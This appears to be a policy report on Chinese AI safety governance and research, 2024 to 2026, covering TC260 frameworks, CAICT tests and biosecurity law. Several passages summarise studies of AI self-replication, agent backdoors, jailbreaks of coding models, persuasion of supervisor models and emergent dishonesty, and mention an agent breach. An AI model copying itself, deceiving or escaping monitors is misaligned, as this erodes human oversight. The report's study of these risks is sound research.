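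Zhuang had mentioned standards for emergency response in August 2024, before the Venice meeting ended on September 8. Framework 1.0 came out the day after the meeting with its own call for emergency plans, drills and a response mechanism for AI incidents, so the dates don't suggest that the state simply adopted measures scientists had proposed. Chinese officials already had long experience with emergency planning for disasters and cyber incidents and would probably have extended it to AI without the dialogues. The dialogues seem more likely to have helped persuade officials that a loss of control was a respectable thing to plan for.

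### The Politburo returns to AI

In early 2025 AI began to appear in plans for national emergencies. The revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 25 lists AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building "a safer China." The Politburo placed AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food and drug safety, and favored preventing harm over reacting to it.

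On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018. Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. According to Beijing Review's English account, he called for faster work on laws, standards and ethical guidelines, and for systems for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" that would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable."

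That last phrase was familiar from 2018, but the request for monitoring and emergency systems was new. ChinaTalk considered Xi's discussion of safety more advanced than in 2018, and possibly than in any earlier statement directly from him. It also found the language closer to the documents CnAISDA had handed out in Paris than to previous policy texts. Both mention early warning, but the Paris text links it to systems that might threaten human existence. The public account of Xi's remarks doesn't specify what to monitor for, so a regulator could meet the request by monitoring for deepfakes.

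The session was mostly about topics other than AI safety. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is about self-reliance, applications and "orderly development," and Xi wanted better domestic chips and software. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* said the main themes were not new, but considered the session a strong signal that the leadership was paying closer attention to both development and safety.

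Xinhua's report is the most extensive public account, as DigiChina's *Forum* points out, so outsiders don't know everything the Politburo heard. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members in April and spoke at the World AI Conference in July. Zheng argued at the conference that once AI is in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." Zheng had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety, so it is plausible that the Politburo heard something similar in April, though only one slide of the July talk dealt with safety and governance.

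### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference and said that humanity should always control AI. The organizers then released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. Several would help against frontier risks if countries carried them out, including shared platforms for safety tests that other countries would recognize, a global framework for "threat information sharing," emergency response, and ways to trace misuse. The plan also proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities, a subject that Framework 1.0 barely covered.

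It is unclear how much weight to give the plan. Premier Li's presence gave it political backing, but it was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for carrying it out. The plan gives the United Nations the central role in AI governance. Two months after the conference, an American official told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI, so agreement on a UN-led testing system was unlikely to come soon.

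### What changed in Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency center, released the second edition of the framework on September 15, 2025. CNCERT organized the drafting under the CAC's guidance. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgments list government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Like the first edition, it is only a TC260 technical document. A third edition followed in September 2026.

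In the preface, the drafters attribute the quick revision to progress "beyond expectation." They cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and small but capable open models that almost anyone can run.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and "derivative" |
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill a non-expert needs | Also explains how models acquire the knowledge |
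| Loss of control | Last item under ethical risks | Also a governance principle, with shutdown mechanisms |
| Open models | Mostly a benefit; flaws can spread through reuse | Also a means for criminals to train "malicious models" |
| Grading | Grades for AI systems, without levels | Five levels of risk and three factors |
| Safety guidelines | By type of developer or user | By stage, from development to use |

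"Derivative" risks are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity and water supplies. The 2024 edition has only two classes of risk and does not include this one, although Geopolitechs says it does. That edition did raise some of the same concerns in other forms, mentioning changing views of employment and listing loss of control as an ethical risk.

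The passage on weapons has changed less than some accounts imply. Framework 1.0 had already warned about non-experts and told developers to leave sensitive weapons data out of training. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang's (2025) report in the state newspaper China Daily, TC260 now explains in the new edition that broad training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some models also look up documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could exploit both.

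This explanation shows a weakness in TC260's own remedy. Excluding weapons data from training does little if the model can search for the same material later. Filtering is still worthwhile because it makes a model less helpful to someone who has no other source, but developers also need to limit what the model can retrieve and what it will do with the results.

TC260 calls the weapons problem a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities," using "loss of control" in its broad Chinese sense. Counting how often Chinese policy documents use the phrase would therefore overstate official concern about rogue AI.

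TC260 also writes that it cannot rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might copy itself, seek power and create "risks of vying with humanity for control." The list of behaviors is nearly the same as in 2024, including the speculative idea that AI might become self-aware, but the problem is now more prominent and the response has changed. A new governance principle deals with trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with it. TC260 says people should keep the final say at critical stages, and systems should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

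Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the new principle is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Experts who explain a document for the regulator have every reason to praise it, but it is still notable that the CAC published an interpretation that addresses humanity's long-term survival.

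A circuit breaker is also a more concrete measure than anything in the first edition. A company could install one in the data center where it runs an agent, and an inspector could check that it works. It would not stop copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers, and an AI capable of deceiving its operators might give them no reason to use it. The framework describes what a control system needs more than how to build one.

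Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. Framework 1.0 had recommended open-source technology as protection against foreign export controls. Its only related warning was that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the products built on it. The second edition repeats and extends that warning, and adds that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models." Its only countermeasure is for developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It does seem inadequate, since it addresses accidental flaws but not deliberate misuse by criminals.

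Their account of the main changes does not include cyberattacks, which the first edition covered in more practical detail than the other two risks.

### How the grading works

Framework 1.0 had called for grades but did not define them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the European standardization expert in China, lists the new levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Under Framework 2.0, assessors should consider where an organization uses the AI, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. A chatbot that writes slogans for one shop would presumably be near the bottom, while an autonomous agent that helps run a regional power grid would score high on all three factors.

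Regulators in fields such as finance or energy are supposed to turn this into their own rules. This makes sense because a banking regulator knows better than TC260 which failures in banking would be serious. TC260 soon called for drafters of a formal grading standard, which suggests that it was serious about this.

However, the scheme suits ordinary products better than frontier risks. One person with a downloaded model could try to make a pathogen without deploying anything at scale or in a sensitive industry. A developer might lose control of a model before it has any users. The level-of-intelligence factor could cover these cases if the standard gave it enough weight on its own. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as still high-level and a bit bureaucratic.

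Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, and the evidence favors them. TC260 released the second edition at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN meetings where China presented a different AI initiative. The first edition had also led to domestic standards, and the framework includes a grading scheme for sector regulators, which diplomatic documents don't usually need. The evidence for a foreign audience is that TC260 published an official English translation and presents the first edition as a way of carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

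### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency guidelines

On October 28, 2025, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017. Under a new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. The article also promotes the use of AI for cybersecurity.

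The article gives developers no duties because it belongs to a chapter on how the state supports cybersecurity. It also doesn't directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes, although a cybersecurity law would be an obvious place to do so. *AI Safety in China #21* found that the legislative plans for 2025 kept a separate AI law on the agenda without making it a priority.

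The emergency guidelines, which TC260 released on September 22, a week after Framework 2.0, are more practical. They give companies that run AI services a procedure for handling incidents. Under this procedure, a company sets up a response team and an escalation plan, holds regular drills, and monitors the model's inputs, outputs and traffic. When an incident occurs, staff classify it, contain it (for example by suspending the service or retraining the model), report it to regulators if it is significant, and review what happened.

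There are three types of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful information, data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data, and attacks include tampering with a model or knocking it offline. Staff then choose one of four severity levels based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security would be at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be one level below.

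TC260's guidelines list the sharing of hacking techniques as an example of a content incident, which would include a chatbot giving a user working instructions for breaking into a company's network. They have no obvious category for an agent that copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown, with no attacker involved. The guidelines don't mention biological weapons or loss of control, although TC260 had just warned in Framework 2.0 about AI competing with humanity for control.

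AI Safety in China argues that the same teams, drills and reporting channels could later handle such cases. A company that has practiced suspending a service within minutes is better prepared for a misbehaving agent. But it first needs a reason to look for the problem, and monitoring for banned content and stolen data may miss an agent that quietly acquires extra access.

### CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks

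In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that is the best evidence against a dramatic reading of these documents. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and considers the technology immature.

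AI Safety in China adds that CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking is therefore not a dismissal.

CAICT's reasoning is open to challenge because it ties loss of control to artificial general intelligence and self-awareness, which makes the danger seem remote. In July, scientists from other CnAISDA members had signed the statement that some existing systems already undermine their creators' control. An agent does not need general intelligence or self-awareness to disable a monitor. Immature technology is also a questionable reason for lower priority, since countermeasures may take years to develop. Still, an institute that has to advise industry this year can defend focusing mostly on harms it can measure.

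CAICT's report contains nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, even though CAICT's head had warned about them at the CnAISDA session four months earlier. The omission may reflect the authors' expertise more than a policy decision. A government white paper on arms control published the same week did mention AI and dual-use chemicals. CAICT also acknowledges that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

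CAICT does not speak for the whole state. Also in November, the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, released a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the deployment of models. But the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. By then, many experts close to the regulator wanted action on frontier risk, but there was much less support among the officials who set the regulator's agenda.

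### CAICT's tests of 15 coding models

CAICT was more worried about cyberattacks. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese companies: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu and two models from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

In one group of tests, people without expertise asked the models in ordinary language for attack code. They got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. In another group, testers gave the models existing code and asked them to rewrite it for malicious use. The models resisted in only 53.7 percent of cases.

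These figures measure both how often the models comply with requests and how capable they are. They don't show that a novice could break into a well-defended network, because working attack code is only one part of an intrusion. But a refusal rate below 40 percent is poor, and the models were already public.

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, found the tests intriguing but noted that CAICT published most of the results without naming the models. A hospital or bank choosing a coding model therefore can't use them to avoid the two high-risk ones. Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must be among the eleven. The totals can't be used to work out a similar minimum for DeepSeek or Zhipu.

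CAICT works with an industry alliance whose members take part in its tests, and they may cooperate only if the results are anonymous. But anonymity weakens the main benefit of third-party evaluation, which is that customers and competitors can put pressure on a company with poor results.

In a separate test, CAICT and the payment company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also reported that harmful outputs from a Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, rose by 200 percent when testers tried to induce them.

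CAICT's first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered loss of control, including an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity." The May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, all 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. Ding first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but withdrew this after finding its coding tests. The correction is fair for cyberattacks, but the coding tests didn't measure whether a model seeks power or resists its operators.

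## What Chinese researchers study and how much they publish, 2024 to 2026

### Counting the papers

Chinese researchers now publish several times as much on frontier AI safety as they did in early 2024, according to Concordia AI's reports.

| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
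| April 2026 | 57 |

The first two rows come from the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. The last two come from the 2026 edition, which AI Safety in China announced on July 14 and EconoTimes summarized in *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). They cover single months, and a month can be unusually busy, for example before a conference deadline, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. But a busy month would not explain a nearly fourfold rise in two years.

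Concordia AI counts preprints as well as published papers, as long as Chinese authors contributed substantially and the work is on large models or AI for science, such as models that design proteins. In 2024 Concordia AI sorted the papers into four main areas:

- alignment
- robustness, or how well a model withstands attacks and disturbances
- systemic safety, which includes cyberattacks and scientific misuse but also deepfake detection and watermarks for AI-generated text
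- monitoring, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model)

These areas are much broader than cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A paper on watermarking counts as much as one on agents that resist shutdown, so the monthly total overstates the amount of work on the three risks.

The exclusion of smaller models works in the other direction, and partly explains why the 2024 edition found so little interpretability research.

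Quality is harder to measure. In 2024 Concordia AI checked whether senior authors in 11 leading groups had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2 percent of their field in a Stanford citation index. Eight of the groups had at least one such author. Concordia AI acknowledges that these measures are incomplete and lag behind current work. They also reflect a researcher's whole career more than the safety papers, and they don't measure influence on developers.

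AI research as a whole has also grown, so safety's share of it may have risen much less than the number of safety papers. Some of the growth in safety papers may also come from researchers following popular topics. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) describes an index of AI research in which mainland China's work was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. Agents are now a very popular topic, and many papers on securing them presumably count as safety research.

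Concordia AI's series covers only China, so it can't show whether China is catching up with the West. Comparing it with a Western paper count under the same rules would probably make China look stronger than a comparison of all the work done would, because Western safety research has been moving from universities into AI companies, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Academics need papers for their careers, but a company can keep its results private or put them in a blog post.

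### The main groups and their subjects

Concordia AI counts a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier-safety papers. In many technical fields, the last authors are the people who guided the work. The 2024 edition lists 11 key groups, and the 2026 edition lists 28, of which 20 are at universities. The count depends heavily on the threshold. It fell from 13 to 11 between the first two editions because Concordia AI raised the threshold, even though more groups were becoming interested in safety.

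Most of the examples below are from the 2024 edition.

| Group | Examples of its work |
|---|---|
| Peking University | Aligning models with social values; using weaker models to correct stronger ones |
| Tsinghua University | Attacks on models that read images and on teams of agents |
| Fudan University | Teaching agents social norms; safe use of software tools |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Risks of AI agents in science |
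| Tianjin University | Tests for power-seeking and self-awareness |
| Microsoft Research Asia | Written safety guidelines for models; misuse in chemistry |
| ByteDance | "Unlearning," or removing specific knowledge from a model |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety benchmarks and, since 2025, reports on frontier risks |

Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has also moved into testing, producing a benchmark for frontier risks with colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark together with a governance framework.

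In an earlier study, researchers at Peking University found that they could recover a model's "belief status" from its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network as it processes text. They used a linear method, essentially a weighted sum of those numbers. This could eventually help to detect deception, because a monitor could compare what a model believes with what it tells people. But it is much easier to read beliefs from a model that has no reason to hide them than from one that does.

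The other study, with researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI, examined backdoors in agents. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants, usually by corrupting some of the training data. The agent works normally until it meets a trigger. For example, a shopping agent might choose one seller's product whenever a request contains a certain word. The researchers tried several kinds of backdoor and had substantial success against agents that shop online or use software tools. Such backdoors are a problem for companies that build products on downloaded models.

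By early 2026 agents had become a major subject. *AI Safety in China #25* lists new Chinese work on deception by agents, weaknesses in how they use tools, and automated red teaming. Much of the later work concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer. According to *AI Safety in China*, Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute built an auditing tool. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and provided a patch, a rare case in which research clearly made a product safer.

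### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the 45-degree line

Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's 2026 count. Its main stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, rather than to work on safety. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models.

The laboratory's guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law," which Yang and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, on which progress follows a 45-degree line if the two grow at the same pace. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the idea at the World AI Conference in July 2024. He said that AI could stray from the line for a while, but that safety should not lag behind capability for long, as it was then doing. He also opposed keeping safety ahead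 of capability for long, because that would hold back technology and industry.

The "law" is a recommendation, since nothing makes safety and capability grow together. It is also hard to apply, because neither has an agreed unit and the angle of the line depends on how one scales the axes. Its appeal is partly political, because it lets a laboratory with a mandate to help industry argue for much more safety work without asking anyone to stop development.

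The laboratory and Concordia AI made the idea more usable in 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two thresholds for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that the drafters consider intolerable. The lines create three zones:

- Green: developers can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: they should strengthen its safeguards and control its release.
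- Red: they should suspend development, deployment or both.

Assessors classify a model by where it would be deployed, where the threat comes from, and what the model can do. For example, a model that writes good attack code is more worrying if it has internet access and can run the code itself. The framework resembles the safety policies of Western developers, but it is voluntary and its drafters can't make a company suspend anything.

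### The laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Lab (2025) applied the framework in a July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It found that none of the recent models it tested had crossed a red line in any of seven areas. That same month, some of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Shanghai statement, which warned of loss of control. The report is noticeably calmer than the statement, but the two are compatible because the laboratory put certain reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication.

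The laboratory updated the report in February 2026. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, including eight Chinese models but none from DeepSeek.

| Risk | Zone in July 2025 | New work in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model past the yellow line | Best model scored 0.335 out of 1 on break-in tests |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yellow not ruled out for most models | None |
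| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Models shifted another model's opinion in 82 to 99 percent of cases |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Small amounts of flawed training data made models dishonest |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits; reminders barely helped |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which agents face repeated threats of termination |

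The laboratory also ran no new tests in 2026 for the seventh area, collusion between agents. The lack of new biological tests is more serious, because the 2025 results did not establish whether most models were already in the yellow zone. The existing tests require models to find errors in laboratory protocols and answer questions about hazardous biology and chemistry.

#### Can an agent break into a network?

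The cyber tests are the most detailed. Many benchmarks give an agent a single machine that is certain to have a weakness, which makes hacking look easier than it is. The laboratory's PACEbench includes more realistic conditions:

- 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine
- 7 tasks with several machines, most of which mix vulnerable and harmless ones
- 5 tasks in which the agent must use one machine to reach the next
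- 3 tasks with a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious traffic

An agent gets up to five attempts at each task. The final score is a weighted average in which the second and third groups count for 30 percent each and the other two for 20 percent each.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model at 0.190, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude solved about 10 of the 17 simple tasks. Harmless machines confused many agents, and no model completed the hardest chain of attacks.

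The report is inconsistent about the firewalls. In the results table, three models each beat one of the three firewalls, but according to the text, no model beat any. The text also refers to seven models, though the table has ten, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS is described in the text as the weakest, though two others scored lower. The most likely explanation is that the drafters carried over some text from an earlier study. If the text is right about the firewalls, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, but the top three stay in the same order.

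The conclusion that AI agents can't carry out full break-ins is now out of date. The tests ended in January 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that by September a nonprofit had investigated OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Liu and colleagues also tested a defense. One agent attacks a web application and writes up any weakness it finds. A second agent uses the write-up to change the code, restarts the application and checks that it still works. The two repeat this for five rounds. By the last round, the defender had fixed the application in 90 percent of cases without disrupting it. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, up to 60 percent of repairs broke the service. Their defense also used over 18 percent fewer tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge). This is probably the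 most immediately useful result in the report, though companies often run much larger and messier software.

#### How much bad data makes a model dishonest?

The work on deception starts from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or answers with subtle errors, can become dishonest about unrelated subjects too. Liu and colleagues found that bad data was enough to cause this even at a share of 1 to 5 percent. Reducing the share made the models only slightly more honest.

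China's filing rules allow up to 4 percent of the hand-checked training data to be flawed. This result suggests that a tolerance of a few percent could be far too high to prevent deception. The check mostly covers content, though, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

The report gives a similar warning about agents that keep memories and build their own tools. Such an agent can remember an unsafe shortcut because it worked, and reuse it. Adding safety reminders to the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. The laboratory was less worried about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because taking part did not seem to make agents less safe.

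#### Training a model to resist persuasion

The persuasion tests are relevant to loss of control because developers increasingly use one AI system to supervise another, and a supervisor isn't much use if the other system can persuade it to drop its objections. In one test, models tried to reverse another model's opinion. In a second, they tried to change its vote and succeeded in 65 to 94 percent of cases.

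To reduce this weakness, the researchers took 9,566 records of human behavior and had GPT-4o add reasoning that showed how people with different personalities resist persuasion. They trained two older Qwen models on these examples, then rewarded them for holding to their views in conversation. The average change of opinion fell by 62 percent in the smaller model and 49 percent in the larger one. Neither lost general ability on standard coding and science tests.

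Those tests can't show whether the models had simply become stubborn. The reward favors keeping a strongly held opinion, whether or not it is right. A good supervisor should resist manipulation but still accept valid corrections, especially from the people in charge of it. Repeating the experiment with good arguments as well as bad ones would be much more informative.

### The Fudan self-replication study

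The Chinese safety study that attracted the most attention abroad came from Fudan University. In December 2024 its researchers reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it run commands, told it to replicate itself, and checked whether it had produced a separate working copy. Each model succeeded in at least half of its trials without human help. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a red line, and contrasted their findings with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported very low self-replication risk for their own models.

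The main criticism is that the task was fairly easy, since copying files and starting a program is routine for a competent agent. To escape from a company, a model would also have to get its weights out of a secure data center, find computers to run on and avoid detection. The models were also following an instruction, so the study is much better evidence of their ability to copy themselves than of their propensity to do so. For an open-weight model, copying alone adds little danger, because anyone can already download the model.

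These criticisms weaken the conclusion, but the result is still useful because it shows that copying, one necessary step in an escape, is no longer an obstacle. In a March 2025 follow-up, the Fudan group tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. Some were small enough to run on a personal computer.

Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a less alarming conclusion four months later, when it placed most models in the green zone for self-replication. It used a stricter definition, which requires a model to install a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about where the red line should be. The 2026 version of the laboratory's test is a better guide to the real danger than a test of simple copying, because the agent has limited resources and repeatedly faces the threat of termination.

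### Who pays for the research

Public institutions appear to pay for most Chinese safety research. Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities, most of which are public, and the government backs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Given its output, the laboratory is probably one of the other eight groups, which would leave at most seven companies or independent organizations.

Independent researchers have few other sources of money. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described their funding as "basically no money," according to EconoTimes. He blamed limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs. Firms that sell safety services are an alternative, but they can only do work that customers will pay for.

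Chinese charities received gifts worth an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Nobody has separated out the amount for AI safety, so the available statistics can't be used to confirm how little it receives. Businesses gave more than three-quarters of the total, so a safety group that wanted to criticize companies might find it hard to raise money.

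Foreign donors face legal obstacles. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner and move the money through that partner's bank account. Since 2023 the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino argues that these rules and the funding structure favor research inside established institutions.

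In the United States, by contrast, Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. It could examine a leading developer's failure without depending on that developer or the government for its budget. A Chinese university group might have the skills for such an investigation but would have less freedom to pursue one against officials' wishes.

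Companies have done little safety research, though the amount is growing. Two of the 11 key groups in 2024 belonged to companies, but one was Microsoft's laboratory in Asia, and the other was ByteDance's, whose relevant safety work came from researchers based in the United States. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and began a global search for 10 researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That is a small team for such a large company, but it could matter more than several university groups because its members would work alongside the people who train the models.

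Other companies have worked with outside partners, as Ant Group did with Tsinghua on OpenClaw. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out in November. Three of its eight contributors were from Z.AI and five were from Concordia AI.

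## Biological misuse: from the biosecurity law to AI rules, 2021 to 2026

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill, and AI mainly affects the knowledge. Governments can limit the help that models give. They can also control laboratories and the sale of biological materials, which guards against attackers whether or not they use AI. China has had a binding law on laboratories and materials since 2021, but for models it mostly has warnings and research.

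### Chatbots and biological design models

A general language model could help someone with little training to understand the scientific literature, plan a project and work out why an experiment failed. It can't supply materials or hands-on laboratory skill, and people disagree about how much the extra knowledge matters. It probably matters most for people who have some laboratory experience but lack expertise in the relevant field.

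Unlike chatbots, biological design models learn from the sequences and structures of proteins or genes instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to develop drugs and enzymes. A novice would struggle to use their output, so the greater concern is that they could extend what a skilled person can do. The usual chatbot safeguard of refusing harmful requests doesn't transfer well, because many design models take no instructions in words and the user never states a purpose that the model could refuse.

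The two classes are starting to merge. CISS's *AI × Bio* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of research infrastructure that connects hypothesis, design and experiment, including automated laboratory work. A user would need less expertise if an agent operated the design model for them.

### The Biosecurity Law and the Tianjin guidelines

China's legislature passed the Biosecurity Law in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it took effect on April 15, 2021. It covers epidemics, laboratory safety, human genetic resources, invasive species, bioterrorism and biological weapons, among other subjects.

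The law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organizations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must first get approval from the authorities or file with them. The law also provides for a control list of important equipment and special biological agents. Buyers must register listed items so that officials can trace them, and individuals may not buy or own them. An organization that does banned research can be fined 1 million to 10 million yuan.

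None of this mentions AI. The law defines biotechnology research broadly, so a lawyer could argue that designing a protein on a computer counts. But approvals and purchase registers are poorly suited to controlling a model that anyone can download. The law does much more to restrict what an attacker could do with a model's advice than to restrict the advice itself.

The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) credits China with significant progress in legislation, laboratory capacity and disease surveillance. It also warns that rapid work in synthetic biology, genomics and "digital biology" has created problems that need a more integrated response. Oversight of AI and biology, for example, is split between an internet agency that regulates chatbots and the health, agriculture and science officials who oversee laboratories.

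The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, also from 2021, address scientists directly. Tianjin University developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. They grew out of a model code of conduct that China had earlier proposed, with Pakistan's support, under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The topics of the ten principles include ethics, compliance with law, management of the research process, training, publication of results and the duties of institutions. Universities and companies can adapt the principles into their own codes.

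The guidelines are voluntary and predate widely available chatbots. A team building a protein model could still usefully follow them, for example by considering possible misuse before publishing its data. But they offer almost no protection against someone who belongs to no institution and has no interest in professional ethics.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. This screening is one of the most useful defenses against AI misuse because it doesn't depend on which model the customer consulted.

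The Biosecurity Law doesn't explicitly require such screening. Its control list could restrict some purchases, depending on what officials put on it, but tracing listed agents is not the same as checking every order. Some Chinese supply is checked voluntarily. GenScript, a large manufacturer with major operations in Nanjing, was a founding member of an international industry group whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

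The United States and Britain were ahead in official guidance, but by less than one might expect. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and his AI Action Plan that July again called for screening requirements tied to federal funding. This approach did not cover customers without such funding. Britain published detailed screening guidance in October 2024, but it was voluntary for suppliers.

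DNA is easy to ship, so a strict rule in one country loses much of its value if customers can order from a supplier elsewhere that doesn't check orders. This gives China and Western governments a practical reason to cooperate, even if they disagree about AI.

### Weapons or research ethics?

Chinese AI documents discuss biology in terms of both weapons and research ethics. TC260 warned in Framework 1.0 about non-experts making biological and chemical weapons, and in Framework 2.0 about models retrieving weapons knowledge. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Framework 2.0 also says that AI will bring new ethical risks in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to obtain.

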